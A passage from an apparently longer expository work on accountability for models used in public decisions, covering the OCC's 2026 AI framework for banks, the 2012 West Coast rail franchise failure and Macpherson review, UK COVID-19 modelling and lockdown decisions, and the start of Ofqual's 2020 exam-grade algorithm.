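The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI. The OCC (2026) tells examiners to consider what happens if a system fails, how much power to act the bank has given it, and how closely people supervise it, and to put less weight on its sophistication. By this standard, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

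The framework also brings back several ideas from 2011. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may keep a complete inventory of its AI systems, name accountable executives and an owner for each use, and arrange independent testing. For important uses, a person may have to approve an output before anyone acts on it, or watch the system with a practical ability to intervene. An accountable executive would be close to a decision owner. But the law firm notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards or new regulatory expectations, so banks don't have to do any of this.

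Other officials want more oversight. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group of state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, had published questions and risk tiers for examining banks' AI. A week later, in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) described state attorneys general as asking Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had kept agentic AI out of their guidance all year.

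The OCC used AI to help prepare its own framework. A footnote says that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved the content, but doesn't name the person.

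## The West Coast rail franchise and Britain's rules for government models

In August 2012, the British government announced that FirstGroup would run the trains between London, Manchester and Glasgow for about 13 years. Seven weeks later it cancelled the award. Officials had used a faulty model to decide how much financial security the bidders had to provide, and had then changed its results. The failure led to a rule that every important government model should have a named senior owner.

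### Why bidders had to provide security

Companies bidding for a rail franchise promise the government yearly payments, called premiums, and the main test for the West Coast line was which bidder promised the most in total. This tempts bidders to forecast more passengers than they will get. The winner runs the trains through a separate company with little money of its own, so if the passengers don't come, the parent company can let it fail. On a long franchise, the parent may already have made a good profit by then.

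The Department for Transport therefore wanted each parent company to commit a subordinated loan, which would cover losses and let the train company keep paying its premiums. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) notes that such loans had usually been small. The loan for the East Coast line in 2007 was £40 million. This time the department wanted a loan big enough for the train company to survive a recession.

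The department had no model for calculating such a loan and no time to build one. Instead it used its "GDP resilience model", which it had built to test a scheme for compensating train companies when the economy grew more slowly than forecast. The model contained 500 scenarios for economic growth, and the department told bidders it would use them roughly as follows.

1. The department and its technical advisers, Atkins, would adjust each bidder's revenue and cost forecasts where they seemed too optimistic.
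2. The model would run the adjusted forecasts through the 500 scenarios and count how often the train company defaulted.
3. If it defaulted too often, the department would increase the loan and run the model again until the result was acceptable. The limit was 4.4%, or 22 scenarios out of 500.

The department kept the model secret, partly because officials knew bidders could challenge its assumptions. It gave bidders a one-page "ready reckoner" instead. Suppose a bidder expected a 5% profit margin, and Atkins thought its forecasts were £400 million too high in total, mostly in the middle years. Under the ready reckoner, the first £100 million required no loan, and the other £300 million required a loan of 60%, or £180 million.

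### Two errors

The model converted all its figures into 2010 prices and never converted the loan back. At 3% inflation, a loss of £100 million in 2010 prices would be about £143 million in 2022 prices, so a loan in 2010 prices would be much too small. The department had calculated a loan of £252 million for First Group, but the corrected figure was about £355 million. The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) put the understatement at nearly 50% in general, though it varied with when the losses occurred.

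The other problem was the elasticity, which measures how strongly passenger numbers respond to the economy. If national output ends up 10% below forecast, an elasticity of 1.4 reduces demand to 0.9^1.4, or 86% of its forecast level, while an elasticity of 1.8 reduces it to 83%. The department used 1.4 in the model but 1.8 when it adjusted the bids. Accountants working for the inquiry estimated that if 1.8 was right, the loans the department requested would have left a default rate of about 30% rather than 4.4%.

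This second error is less clear-cut, because the lower figure came from newer industry guidance, which the department formally adopted that August, and may have been the better estimate. But a result that moves from 4.4% to 30% when one uncertain input changes is a weak basis for a commercial decision. The accountants Grant Thornton had reported in March 2012 that the size of the loan was sensitive to the department's settings. The National Audit Office could not tell what the department did with that report.

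### The committee's own figures

On 27 June 2012, 14 officials met to decide the size of the loans. The ready reckoner gave £252 million for First Group and nothing for Virgin, which had run the line since 1997. The committee asked First Group for £190 million, on top of £10 million of share capital, and Virgin for £40 million.

Some of those at the meeting thought it odd to ask Virgin for no loan when the two bids looked about equally risky for the first ten years. They also discussed the possibility that a larger loan would drive First Group out of the competition. The first point made commercial sense, but the department had told bidders in February that the model would determine the loan, and nobody at the meeting mentioned that guidance. Sam Laidlaw's team interviewed all 14 officials and still could not establish exactly how they had arrived at their figures. Laidlaw saw no evidence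 of deliberate bias against Virgin, although his team could not search all the emails.

Officials' later statements to their superiors matter more in deciding who was responsible. In July, a paper for the same committee described First Group's loan as reflecting "the view taken by the Department" after the department had adjusted the bid. The paper for the more senior committee left those words out, so the loan seemed to follow directly from the adjustments. In August, officials told the minister who had to approve the award that the department had calculated the loan to keep the probability of default at 4.4%.

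The figure gained authority inside the government because it appeared to come from a model. The minister who was supposed to answer for the decision believed this, but officials had chosen the figure themselves. Laidlaw did not decide whether anyone had misled the minister on purpose, because the department was conducting separate personnel investigations.

### How the errors came out

Several reviews had missed the problem. In July the Major Projects Authority, which reviews large government projects, spent three days on the franchise and gave it a green rating, but its review was not designed to check the modelling. The department's internal auditors were encouraged to wait and draw lessons after the contract was signed. The department's outside lawyers questioned the use of discretion within a week of the June meeting, but the officials they told seem not to have passed the warning to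 their superiors.

Virgin complained repeatedly and went to court on 28 August, the day before the department was due to sign the contract. The department hired the accountants PwC to help prepare its defence, and their work exposed the inflation error. The most effective check was therefore a legal challenge from a losing bidder with a lot of money at stake, which few people affected by a government model can afford to bring.

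By December 2012 the department had put the cost at £8.9 million: £1.9 million for running the competition, £2.7 million for preparing the legal defence and £4.3 million for advisers on the reviews that followed. Repaying the bidders would cost about £40 million, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *NAO calls for lessons to be learnt over West Coast* (2012). The chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put the taxpayer's bill at £50 million "at the very least" in the committee's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition* (2013). Virgin kept running the trains under a new deal.

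It is unclear whether correct figures would have changed the winner. First Group had offered premiums worth £5.5 billion, £600 million more than Virgin, but it might not have accepted a much larger loan.

Nobody had been in charge of the whole process. Three directors general shared responsibility for rail. The role of senior responsible owner was meant to pass from one official to another when the department invited bids, and from January to March 2012 nobody clearly held it. Laidlaw could not find out who had decided to use the model for the loans. The analysts who built it seem to have thought it was somebody else's job to check whether its results made sense. Mowshowitz had warned of this danger in 1977.

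Laidlaw was on the department's board and had attended the meeting that approved the invitation to bid, so his inquiry was not fully independent. But the National Audit Office, which works for Parliament, examined the same evidence and criticised the department on much the same grounds. The department suspended some officials. Laidlaw named none of them and made no findings about individual blame.

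### The Macpherson review

In October 2012 the heads of the civil service asked Nick Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to find out how well departments checked their models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) collected departments' lists of their "business critical" models and found hundreds in use, including forecasts of pension spending and the formula for sharing out police funding. Simple checks, such as review by a colleague, were widespread, but practice varied a lot within and between departments.

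The review recommended a single senior responsible owner for each model throughout its life. Important advice to ministers based on a model should summarise how people had checked it, including any scrutiny by experts. It should also confirm that the owner was satisfied on these points:

- the checks were appropriate and followed the rules;
- the people using the model understood its risks, limitations and main assumptions;
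- they were using its results appropriately.

If there was no time for proper checks, officials should say so. Each department's accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its spending, should confirm in the annual report that a suitable system of checks was in place. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) describes accounting officers as responsible for overseeing how models are used and checked.

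The last of the owner's three confirmations is the most relevant to the West Coast case. The GDP resilience model might have been good enough for its original purpose, but under this requirement a named person would have had to confirm that it was also good enough for setting loans.

### Who signs what

The Aqua Book, first published in 2015, turned these recommendations into guidance for analysts. UKHSA, the government's health security agency, lists three roles from the earlier version: commissioner, analyst and assurer. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), adds an approver. A committee can fill a role, but one person must be accountable for it.

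1. The commissioner asks for the analysis. They should tell the analyst about deadlines, known uncertainties and how much uncertainty the decision can bear. They sign off a specification of the question and then the analytical plan, and at the end they accept the work as fit for purpose.
2. The analyst writes both documents, does the work and checks it. They should record the data, the methods and any changes to the plan. A log of assumptions should say who made each one, why, and who signed it off.
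3. The assurer reviews the analyst's checks, does more if necessary and reports errors to the analyst. They then confirm to the approver that the analyst has properly scoped, carried out, tested and documented the work.
4. The approver, often a senior analyst or the senior responsible officer, examines what both have done and confirms that the checks were adequate.

The assurer has to check whether the calculation does what its designers intended and whether it suits the decision. The West Coast model failed on both counts, because the inflation error was a mistake in the calculation and the model had been designed for a different purpose.

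Only some of these rules are compulsory. All analysis must be checked, and the analyst and assurer must be different people. Most of the other duties are worded as "should", which means people must comply or explain why not. In quick or simple work, one person may hold several of the other roles, so the official who wanted a particular number could also approve it.

### Have departments followed the rules?

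Some departments soon published lists of their critical models, although the review had only suggested this. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills published *BIS business critical models* (2014) in June, and the Cabinet Office (2014) followed in September. The Ministry of Defence also published an early list, *Business critical models* (2014).

Departments also reviewed their own progress that summer, and the findings appeared the following March in *Review of quality assurance of government analytical models* (Macpherson, 2015). The Treasury later told Parliament that individual departments were mainly responsible for carrying out the recommendations (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the HM Treasury*). The Government Actuary's Department took stock after five years in *The Macpherson Review* (2018), looking for guidance on checking models, among other things.

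A list or a guidance document is easy to verify, but a department can have both and still rely on a bad model. The tax authority, HMRC, goes further by having a small team independently review a sample of its critical models. The energy department trains staff to find faults by giving them a sabotaged model.

Errors still get through. The Department for Education's checks failed to catch a mistake in its school funding allocations for 2024–25. The department investigated internally, then commissioned and published an independent review, which praised the team for taking responsibility. In the West Coast case, that process began only because of a lawsuit.

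### AI under the same rules

The 2025 edition treats AI systems, including machine-learned models, as usually "black box" models, whose workings people cannot see or easily understand. It applies the same four roles to them. Its scope is broader than that of the American bank regulators' model-risk guidance, which leaves out generative AI.

Before starting, the commissioner and analyst should discuss whether such a model is appropriate at all, considering the ethics, data protection law and whether the organisation has the necessary skills. The analyst should consider keeping some data aside for a final test, comparing a generative system's output with answers known to be correct, setting up automatic warnings for unexpected behaviour, and planning when to retrain the model. Subject experts have to do more of the checking, because they can judge the results even when nobody can follow the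 calculation.

Testing a system's outputs works best where correct answers exist. A system that sorts letters from the public can be tested on letters that staff have already sorted. Nobody had a correct answer for the West Coast loan. PwC could find the inflation error because it could follow how the model handled prices. If an AI system had produced the £252 million figure, an assurer might have thought it plausible and had no calculation to check for a missing step.

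### What a named owner can and cannot change

A named owner for the model would have helped with several things that went wrong in 2012. The lawyers and advisers who had doubts would have known whom to tell. The owner would have had to approve the new use of the model, and could not have said afterwards that it was another team's job.

But an owner needs time and expertise to check a model rather than just sign it off. The department was determined to finish before Virgin's contract ran out in December, and it had cut staff and gone without its usual outside financial advisers. It had also gone through four permanent secretaries, its most senior officials, in two years, so an owner might have left before anyone discovered the mistake. The National Audit Office found that senior managers had been too reassured by reviews with a narrow scope. An owner's signature could easily reassure them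 in the same way.

Some organisations told Macpherson's team that people check models more carefully when their reputation or bonus depends on it. But the review also favoured a "no-blame" culture, because people hide mistakes they expect to be punished for. One department held regular meetings at which every modeller had to describe an error. The two approaches are compatible if a model's owner is penalised for ignoring or concealing problems, but not for every honest mistake.

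The owner of a model is also not necessarily responsible for the decision made with it. The June committee changed the loans after the model had produced its figures, so a model owner could truthfully have vouched for the calculation without knowing what the minister would be told. To prevent this, officials would have to show the minister both the model's figure and their own, and name the person who made the change.

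## Pandemic projections and the British lockdown decisions

During the COVID-19 pandemic, British ministers told the country that they were "following the science", and much of that science consisted of models of how the virus would spread. The best known was the model behind Report 9, which a team at Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. The report estimated that 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody acted against the virus. A week later, the government ordered people to stay at home.

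### How an epidemic model works

The simplest epidemic models divide a population into people who can still catch the disease, those who are infectious, and those who have recovered or died. *Commentary on Ferguson, et al* (Eubank, Eckstrand and colleagues, 2020) calls this type of model the workhorse of twentieth-century epidemiology. For each day, the computer calculates how many people catch the disease and how many stop being infectious. New infections depend on how many people are infectious, how many others they meet, and how many of those can still catch the disease.

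The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If it is 2.4, then 1,000 infected people infect 2,400 others, who infect 5,760, and the fifth round brings almost 80,000 new infections. Infections start to fall once fewer than 1/2.4 of the population, or 42%, can still catch the disease. By then a great many people are infectious, so the epidemic continues well past that point. In the simplest model, the share of people who are eventually infected, *z*, satisfies

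*z* = 1 − e^(−R₀*z*)

which gives 88% when R₀ is 2.4.

Keeping people apart lowers the reproduction number. Halving contacts would reduce it from 2.4 to 1.2, so the epidemic would still grow, but more slowly and to a smaller size. Cutting contacts by 60% would reduce the number to 0.96, and the epidemic would shrink. Report 9 called the first approach mitigation and the second suppression. Under suppression, most people never become immune, so infections can surge again when restrictions end.

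Such models usually hold people's behaviour constant unless a policy changes it. But Hallett (2025) points out in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that people changed their behaviour a lot during the pandemic, often unpredictably. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chaired the public inquiry into Britain's response.

### Mitigation or suppression

Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who had advised British governments on outbreaks since 2001, led the Imperial team. Its program, CovidSim, simulated individual people in households, schools and workplaces. The team had to choose the reproduction number, the share of infected people who would need intensive care or die, how much each measure would reduce contact, and how many people would comply.

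The table shows results for a reproduction number of 2.4. The first and last rows come from *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. The two middle rows are the first row's figures reduced by the percentages in that report.

| Policy | Deaths | Intensive care beds needed at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine their households, keep over-70s apart | about 255,000 | about 59,000 |
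| The same, and close schools and universities | about 357,000 | about 41,000 |
| Suppression: distancing for everyone, isolation, household quarantine, and closed schools and universities | 39,000 | 4,900 |

The best mitigation policy would have halved deaths, but patients would still have needed several times more intensive care beds than the country had. Only suppression would have brought demand close to what hospitals could handle.

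In the model, adding school closures to the other mitigation measures lowered the epidemic's peak but increased deaths by about 100,000. Deaths rose because the measures were temporary, and many people they had protected for a few months could still catch the virus afterwards.

In the suppression runs, distancing began whenever weekly intensive care cases rose above a trigger and stopped when they had fallen far enough. In the run in the table, distancing was in force 71% of the time. With a reproduction number of 2.6, raising the trigger from 60 cases a week to 400, which delayed distancing, increased projected deaths from 12,000 to 48,000.

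Report 9 also stated that "we do not consider the ethical or economic implications", a passage quoted in *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, which criticises lockdowns. So the report could show that suppression would save more lives than mitigation, but not whether two years of restrictions were worth it.

### Half a million deaths by multiplication

A short calculation gives a figure close to 510,000 without a simulation. Great Britain had about 65 million people, and the team estimated an average fatality rate of about 0.9% of those infected. If 88% of people catch the virus, as in the simple formula, then 65 million × 0.88 × 0.009 gives about 515,000 deaths.

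The close match is partly luck. People mostly meet the same few people, so the virus would probably infect fewer of them than the formula predicts. Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports that the government's worst case had up to 80% of people infected. At 80%, there would be 468,000 deaths, still more than nine-tenths of the Imperial figure.

The number was not new either. The journalists Grey and MacAskill report that on 2 March, two weeks before Report 9, the government's modelling committee had warned of more than 500,000 deaths.

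Halving the fatality rate in this multiplication would halve the projected deaths, while raising the reproduction number from 2.4 to 2.6 added only 40,000. A minister who wanted to test the projection would have done best to ask how sure the scientists were of the fatality rate.

Unlike multiplication, the simulation could estimate when patients would arrive, how many would need a bed at once, and how combinations of measures would change both. These estimates mattered more for policy than the death toll, because they showed that patients would overwhelm the hospitals even with mitigation.

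The scenario of 510,000 deaths assumed that people would carry on as normal while hospitals filled up, which was unlikely. Britain did act, so the actual death toll neither confirms nor refutes the scenario. Sweden provides a partial test of that assumption. UnHerd (2025), a commentary site, notes that the same modellers predicted an unprecedented loss of life there without a lockdown. Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures and ended up with one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in western Europe. This suggests that voluntary changes in behaviour, which the scenario left out, can greatly reduce deaths, although Sweden differs from Britain in other ways.

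Outsiders could eventually check the calculation. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provided files for reproducing the British results, and CODECHECK, a scheme that reruns researchers' programs, certified them. The certification is good evidence that the program produced the published tables, but it does not test the model's assumptions.

### Did Report 9 cause the lockdown?

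The government published Report 9 on its website as modelling that had "informed policymaking in the UK and other countries", but the report's exact influence is harder to establish. On the day it came out, the government was already advising people to isolate if they were ill, quarantine with their households and keep their distance from others, so its publication cannot have prompted that advice. The advisers did know of similar results, however. On 3 March they had considered another Imperial paper, *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), on what such measures might achieve.

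New data also mattered. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than the government had thought, and that its plan to slow the spread might overwhelm the health service. According to records of a 16 March meeting of ministers and officials, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), further action should be taken "on the basis of the NHS capacity model".

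The modelling, along with the case numbers, probably changed the policy. If the modelling had shown that mitigation would keep patients within the hospitals' capacity, ministers would have had much less reason to abandon it. The results indicated that the British ministers' existing plan would fail, whereas Song Jian's projections supported something Chinese leaders already wanted.

### From the modellers to the ministers

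Modelling reached ministers in three steps.

1. Modellers from several universities compared their results in a committee called SPI-M-O.
2. SPI-M-O reported to SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which combined the modelling with medicine, virology and behavioural science. SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022.
3. SAGE's chairs briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, and other ministers. They were Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England.

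This system included rival models by design. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020) describes the one from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. But Leon Danon, a modeller on the committee, told the Inquiry that the Imperial and London School teams dominated the committee, which he thought made the advice less robust.

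SAGE gave ministers one agreed view, usually without recording who had disagreed. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on the modelling committee, objected that this steered ministers towards a narrow set of options. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, defended the practice. He argued that the prime minister, if given several opinions, would ask which one to trust and end up relying on one person. Hallett largely sides with Van-Tam but wants the minutes to record how confident the group is and why it is uncertain, which SAGE had done only occasionally.

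The scientists heard little back from government. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, Ferguson (2023) says he never met or corresponded with a minister during the pandemic. James Rubin, who chaired the group on behaviour, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". This separation protected the scientists from political pressure, but it also meant that ministers seldom questioned the people who had done the work.

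Some ministers would have struggled to question the projections anyway. In July 2020 Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson had trouble with "the whole concept of doubling times", which arguments about when to act depend on.

There was also no comparable model of what a lockdown would cost. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that the uncertainties made a meaningful estimate of the overall economic cost impossible. In September 2020 a briefing paper for the chancellor called a proposed short lockdown "catastrophic", but did not analyse what would happen to the economy without one. King and Kraemer had found that each side of an argument in Washington wanted its own numbers, but in Britain the economic side had very few to set against the health side's detailed ones.

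### What was the government trying to achieve?

The modellers often did not know what the government wanted. John Edmunds of the London School told the Inquiry that the committee took too long to examine lockdowns closely. Hallett reports that he had doubted whether politicians would accept "such radical measures", and that the modellers therefore spent too little time on lockdowns in early March. The Inquiry agreed that the lack of clearly stated objectives limited the value of SAGE's advice.

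This is a serious problem because ministers cannot choose an option that nobody has modelled. The scientists guessed what politicians would accept, and so narrowed the choice before politicians saw it. Insiders working on Clinton's health plan likewise dropped ideas early if they did not expect the Congressional Budget Office to credit those ideas with savings.

On 9 March, Vallance told ministers that the measures had two aims, to lower the peak so that the health service could cope and to reduce deaths, according to extracts from meeting records published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). These aims can conflict. In Report 9's projections, adding school closures to the best mitigation policy lowered the peak but increased deaths. A modeller would have needed to know which aim came first, which only a minister could properly decide.

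### "Following the science"

Ministers used some version of "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, while refusing to publish most of that science. The government released the first SAGE papers on 20 March but kept the minutes secret until 29 May, so nobody outside government could compare a decision with the advice behind it until then.

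The scientists say they only gave advice. Vallance told the Inquiry that "science advisers advise and ministers decide". Whitty called the slogan "following the science" potentially misleading, because ministers rightly weighed economic and social matters too. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) called the slogan unhelpful for the same reason. Ferguson thinks scientists should not use their position to campaign for a policy, since they have no more democratic right to decide it than any other citizen.

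Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, was among the politicians who defended the phrase. He said it did not place too much responsibility on scientists, because politicians considered the advice and then took the decision. Johnson said he had realised by the end of February 2020 that many decisions were moral and political ones that only elected politicians could take, but his government went on using the phrase.

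Members of Parliament were less sure that the separation between advice and decision had mattered much in practice. In 2021 two parliamentary committees published a joint report, *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date*, which found that the early response showed groupthink and departed little from the scientific advice. The committees asked whether ministers should have acted more cautiously in the first weeks despite SAGE's advice.

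The two accounts are compatible. Ministers could have rejected the advice but in the first weeks mostly accepted it, and they remained responsible for doing so. But if the advice was too cautious about strict measures, as Edmunds's evidence suggests, the scientists share responsibility for its quality.

After the spring, "following the science" poorly described what the government did. In July 2020 it lifted most restrictions in England despite advice that this was risky. In September Johnson met with dissenting scientists, and that autumn the government imposed only weak restrictions despite warnings. At the end of October it ordered a second lockdown, which it justified to the public partly with draft worst-case scenarios.

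These scenarios showed the worst that could realistically happen if the government took no countermeasures. When that did not happen, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for bad predictions. An algorithm had been blamed for England's exam grades that summer, and now the modellers were blamed for figures that ministers had chosen to present. Hallett concludes that ministers failed to grasp the difference between a scenario and a forecast. That may be true, but the misunderstanding was also convenient for them, because a forecast of disaster justifies a lockdown better than a worst-case scenario does.

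### The Omicron scenarios

In December 2021 the new Omicron variant was spreading extremely fast. A paper from mid-December, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), shows how officials estimated the danger.

- On 12 December there were about 78,000 new Omicron infections.
- Infections were growing by 40% a day. After four days that made 78,000 × 1.4⁴, or about 300,000 a day.
- During the recent wave of the Delta variant, 0.78% of infected people had gone to hospital. The same share of 300,000 is about 2,300 admissions a day, which nobody could now prevent.

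The last step assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta, and nobody knew whether it was. On 22 December the modelling committee, SPI-M-O (2021), wrote that severity was still extremely difficult to estimate precisely, although early figures had arrived from South Africa, Scotland and England.

The scenarios that caused the most alarm also assumed that Omicron was about as severe as Delta. On Twitter, the journalist Fraser Nelson asked Graham Medley, the committee's co-chair, why the scenarios did not include a much milder variant. Medley replied that the modellers generally modelled what they were asked to, and that decision-makers were mainly interested in situations where they had to decide something. His reply suggests that officials wanted to know what further restrictions could achieve if things went badly, and did not ask for a scenario in which none were needed.

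A mild scenario would have been useful because it might have shown ministers that they did not need to act. Concentrating on the bad cases made some sense while infections were doubling every two days, because a variant half as severe would have produced the same number of admissions only two days later. But daily infections could not keep growing by 40% a day, because they would have exceeded the British population in little more than two weeks. Once growth slowed, severity would largely determine how many people ended up in hospital. If nobody requests the scenario that could change a decision, the modelling is more likely to justify the decision than to inform it.

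The projections did not settle the matter in this case. Johnson's government kept the limited measures it had introduced in England earlier in December 2021, such as advice to work from home, and decided against stricter ones. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland went further and closed nightclubs after Christmas. Omicron turned out to be less severe than earlier variants, but so many people caught it that more than 30,000 died with COVID-19 in the UK between November 2021 and June 2022.

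The Inquiry found that all four governments took a risk, and that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. Ministers could hardly attribute England's decision to the models. The decision may have been right, but the good outcome does not prove it, because ministers decided before anyone had reliable figures for severity.

### What the Inquiry concluded

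In November 2025, the Inquiry described all four governments' response as "too little, too late". It rejected the claim that they were wrong to lock down on 23 March 2020. By then, it found, they had "clear and compelling advice" to do so. But it blamed their earlier delays for leaving them no alternative. If they had introduced the voluntary measures before 16 March, a compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

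Hallett praised SAGE for high-quality advice under great pressure. She was much harsher about the centre of government, where, the BBC reported, she found a "toxic and chaotic" culture that affected the quality of advice and decision-making. She also found that governments, by saying they were following the science, "downplayed their responsibility for their own decision-making", and added that this might have contributed to the abuse scientists received from the public. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, thought ministers had used the slogan as a "shield" to hide their part in unpopular decisions.

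Most of the remedies concern advice. In a future emergency, governments should publish scientific and economic advice, and the minutes of expert groups, as early as possible. The government's science office should keep a register of experts that anyone suitable can apply to join, so that the same few teams do not dominate. Ministers and officials should receive training in basic scientific and modelling concepts.

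The UK Government replied in March 2026 and accepted that there had been a failure "to turn scientific advice into coherent policy in a transparent, methodical way". By then a different government was in power. Johnson had left office in September 2022, so he did not lose a post because of the finding.

### The 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's most quoted finding came from a model. The Inquiry said in its executive summary that modelling "has established" that a compulsory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the real one, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported this as the effect of a week's delay.

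The 48% came from Ferguson's evidence and an academic paper by members of the Imperial team. The Inquiry worked out the 23,000 by subtracting the model's estimate from the actual number of deaths. The two figures imply that about 48,000 people died in the first wave, and that about 25,000 would have died with an earlier lockdown.

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's statistics watchdog, wrote to the Inquiry. Its letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" made the result sound too certain. The watchdog had also asked Ferguson exactly what the model had compared. The model's alternative scenario moved both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, but the summary mentioned only the lockdown.

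This difference matters because the voluntary measures had already reduced contact. Moving both the measures and the lockdown earlier has people keeping apart from 9 March, when far fewer are infected. If the lockdown alone had moved, infections would have grown unchecked until 16 March, and the model's estimate of lives saved would presumably have been lower than 23,000.

Carl Heneghan, one of the dissenting scientists at Johnson's meeting in September 2020, and his colleague Tom Jefferson made broader objections, reported in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026). They argued that nobody can test assumptions about how people would have reacted to earlier restrictions. They also accused the Inquiry of presenting a scenario as a fact after it had criticised ministers for confusing scenarios with forecasts. That criticism is fair, but their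 complaint that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study is weaker, because the estimate also appeared in a published academic paper.

UnHerd challenged the finding itself, citing a study in *Health Economics* which found that countries that introduced lockdown policies earlier did not have lower excess deaths. Such comparisons are difficult because countries also differ in when the virus arrived, how crowded they are and how people behave without orders. The study is a reason to doubt any precise figure, but it does not show that locking down a week earlier would have made no difference in England.

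Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied to the watchdog in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He accepted that "established" was too definite and pointed out that the full report says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented 23,000 deaths. He defended the conclusion that the lockdown came a week too late, saying it rested on all the evidence and not on one model. He was less convincing about what the model had compared. He wrote that the paper had not made this clear and that Ferguson's explanation "does not change the position", but the explanation does change what the 23,000 figure measures, even if the lockdown did come too late. The Inquiry did not withdraw the figure, but it introduced stricter checks on statistics in its summaries and promised to publish the letter alongside its report.

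## The 2020 exam grades in England and the blaming of an algorithm

When the British government closed England's schools in March 2020, it cancelled that summer's exams. These included A levels, which students usually take at 18 and which universities use to decide whom to admit. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, replaced the exams with grades that a computer calculated mainly from each school's past results. Students received their A-level grades on 13 August, and the government abandoned the calculated grades four days later. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm".

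### What the minister asked for

On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". According to the Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020), Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that its first choice had been to hold exams with students spaced apart, its second to delay them, and its third to use calculated grades. Taylor said Williamson then cancelled the exams without consulting Ofqual further. The education department replied, in FE News' *Mutant Algorithm Exam Fiasco*, that it had discussed the options with Ofqual before any decision, which may be consistent with Taylor's account.

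The simplest replacement for exams was to ask the teachers. Schools sent in the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and ranked the students from best to worst. Ofqual's interim report on the method, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), shows that the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A and A* (the top grade) from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a good day. That is a reasonable way to judge one student, but some students have a bad day every year, so predicting a good day for everyone makes the overall results too high.

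Earlier research suggested that only about half of teachers' predicted grades were exactly right, but that teachers were good at ranking students. Ofqual therefore kept the rankings and, except in small classes, ignored the predicted grades.

### From a school's past to a student's grade

For each subject in each school, the calculation had four main steps.

1. It took the school's A-level results from the previous three years and worked out what share of students had achieved each grade or better.
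2. It adjusted these shares if this year's students had done better or worse than earlier ones in their GCSEs, the exams that students take at 16.
3. It gave out grades in rank order. If the adjusted share for an A* was 10% and the class had 30 students, the top three got an A*.
4. It moved the grade boundaries for the whole country until the national totals matched a national prediction. This changed the grades of some students close to a boundary.

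The formula for the second step was

predicted share = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of the school's past students who achieved the grade or better. The term *q* is the share predicted for the 2020 students, and *p* is the share predicted for the past students, both based on a national table of how students with similar GCSE results usually do. The proportion of students whose GCSE results Ofqual could find is *r*, so the adjustment was smaller where records were missing.

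Suppose a school has entered 60 students for a subject over the past three years, and none got an A*. This year it has 20 students. Nineteen have the same middling GCSE results as all the earlier students, but one is in the top tenth nationally. In Ofqual's sample table, students in the top tenth have a 36.1% chance of an A*, and the middling students have 0.2%. The calculation below assumes complete records.

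| Grade or better | Past share | Adjustment (points) | Predicted share | Students out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +1.8 | 1.8% | 0.4, rounded to 0 |
| A | 5% | +3.7 | 8.7% | 1.7, rounded to 2 |
| B | 20% | +3.9 | 23.9% | 4.8, rounded to 5 |
| C | 50% | +2.7 | 52.7% | 10.5, rounded to 11 |
| D | 80% | +1.1 | 81.1% | 16.2, rounded to 16 |
| E | 95% | +0.2 | 95.2% | 19.0, rounded to 19 |

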